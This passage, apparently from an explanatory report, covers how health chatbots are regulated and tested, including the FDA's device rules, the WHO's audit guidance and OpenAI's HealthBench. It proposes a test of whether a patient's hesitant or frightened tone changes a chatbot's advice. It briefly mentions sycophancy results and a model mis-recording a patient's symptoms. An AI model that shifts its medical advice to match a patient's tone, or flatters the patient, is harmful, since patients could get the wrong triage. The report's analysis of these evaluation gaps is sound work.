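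These proposals apply only to medical devices, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. According to KevinMD, the agency's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions contains little about symptom checkers and health chatbots. Covington notes that the August paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

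Martin and Peile argue that ChatGPT Health already counts as a medical device. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but US law lets the FDA infer a product's intended use from other evidence, such as its design and how customers are known to use it. The argument seems reasonable, since people do ask chatbots whether they need a doctor, but the FDA hasn't adopted it.

Sources disagree about whether the agency has approved any device of this kind. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised one that uses generative AI. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the agency cleared a product from the company UpDoc, in which a language model talks to the patient and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. They may be using different definitions. In UpDoc's design, tone could affect the decision only by changing the facts that the model passes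 to the protocol, for instance if the model recorded "sort of breathing" as "breathing".

### The WHO and developers' own tests

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance recommending that governments require independent audits of large multimodal models used in health. The audits would take place after release, when a model is in use on a large scale, and would break down results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Auditors could add people who write hesitantly or have limited English, but the recommendation doesn't include this, and WHO guidance doesn't bind developers.

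OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, covers related problems, including emergency referrals and how models respond to uncertainty. It uses criteria written by physicians to grade models' replies to 5,000 health conversations. It also measures how much the quality of replies varies when a model answers the same conversation several times, which is close to a resampling baseline. It doesn't pair each conversation with a hedged or frightened version, so it can't measure how often a change in style shifts the answer.

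OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, included HealthBench scores and separate results for sycophancy. Neither shows whether patients get different advice when they sound unsure. OpenAI may have added such a test since then, and other developers may run one without publishing it. HealthBench's conversations and grading criteria are public, so an outside group could rewrite the conversations to make the patient sound more or less sure, and have physicians check that the facts stayed the same.
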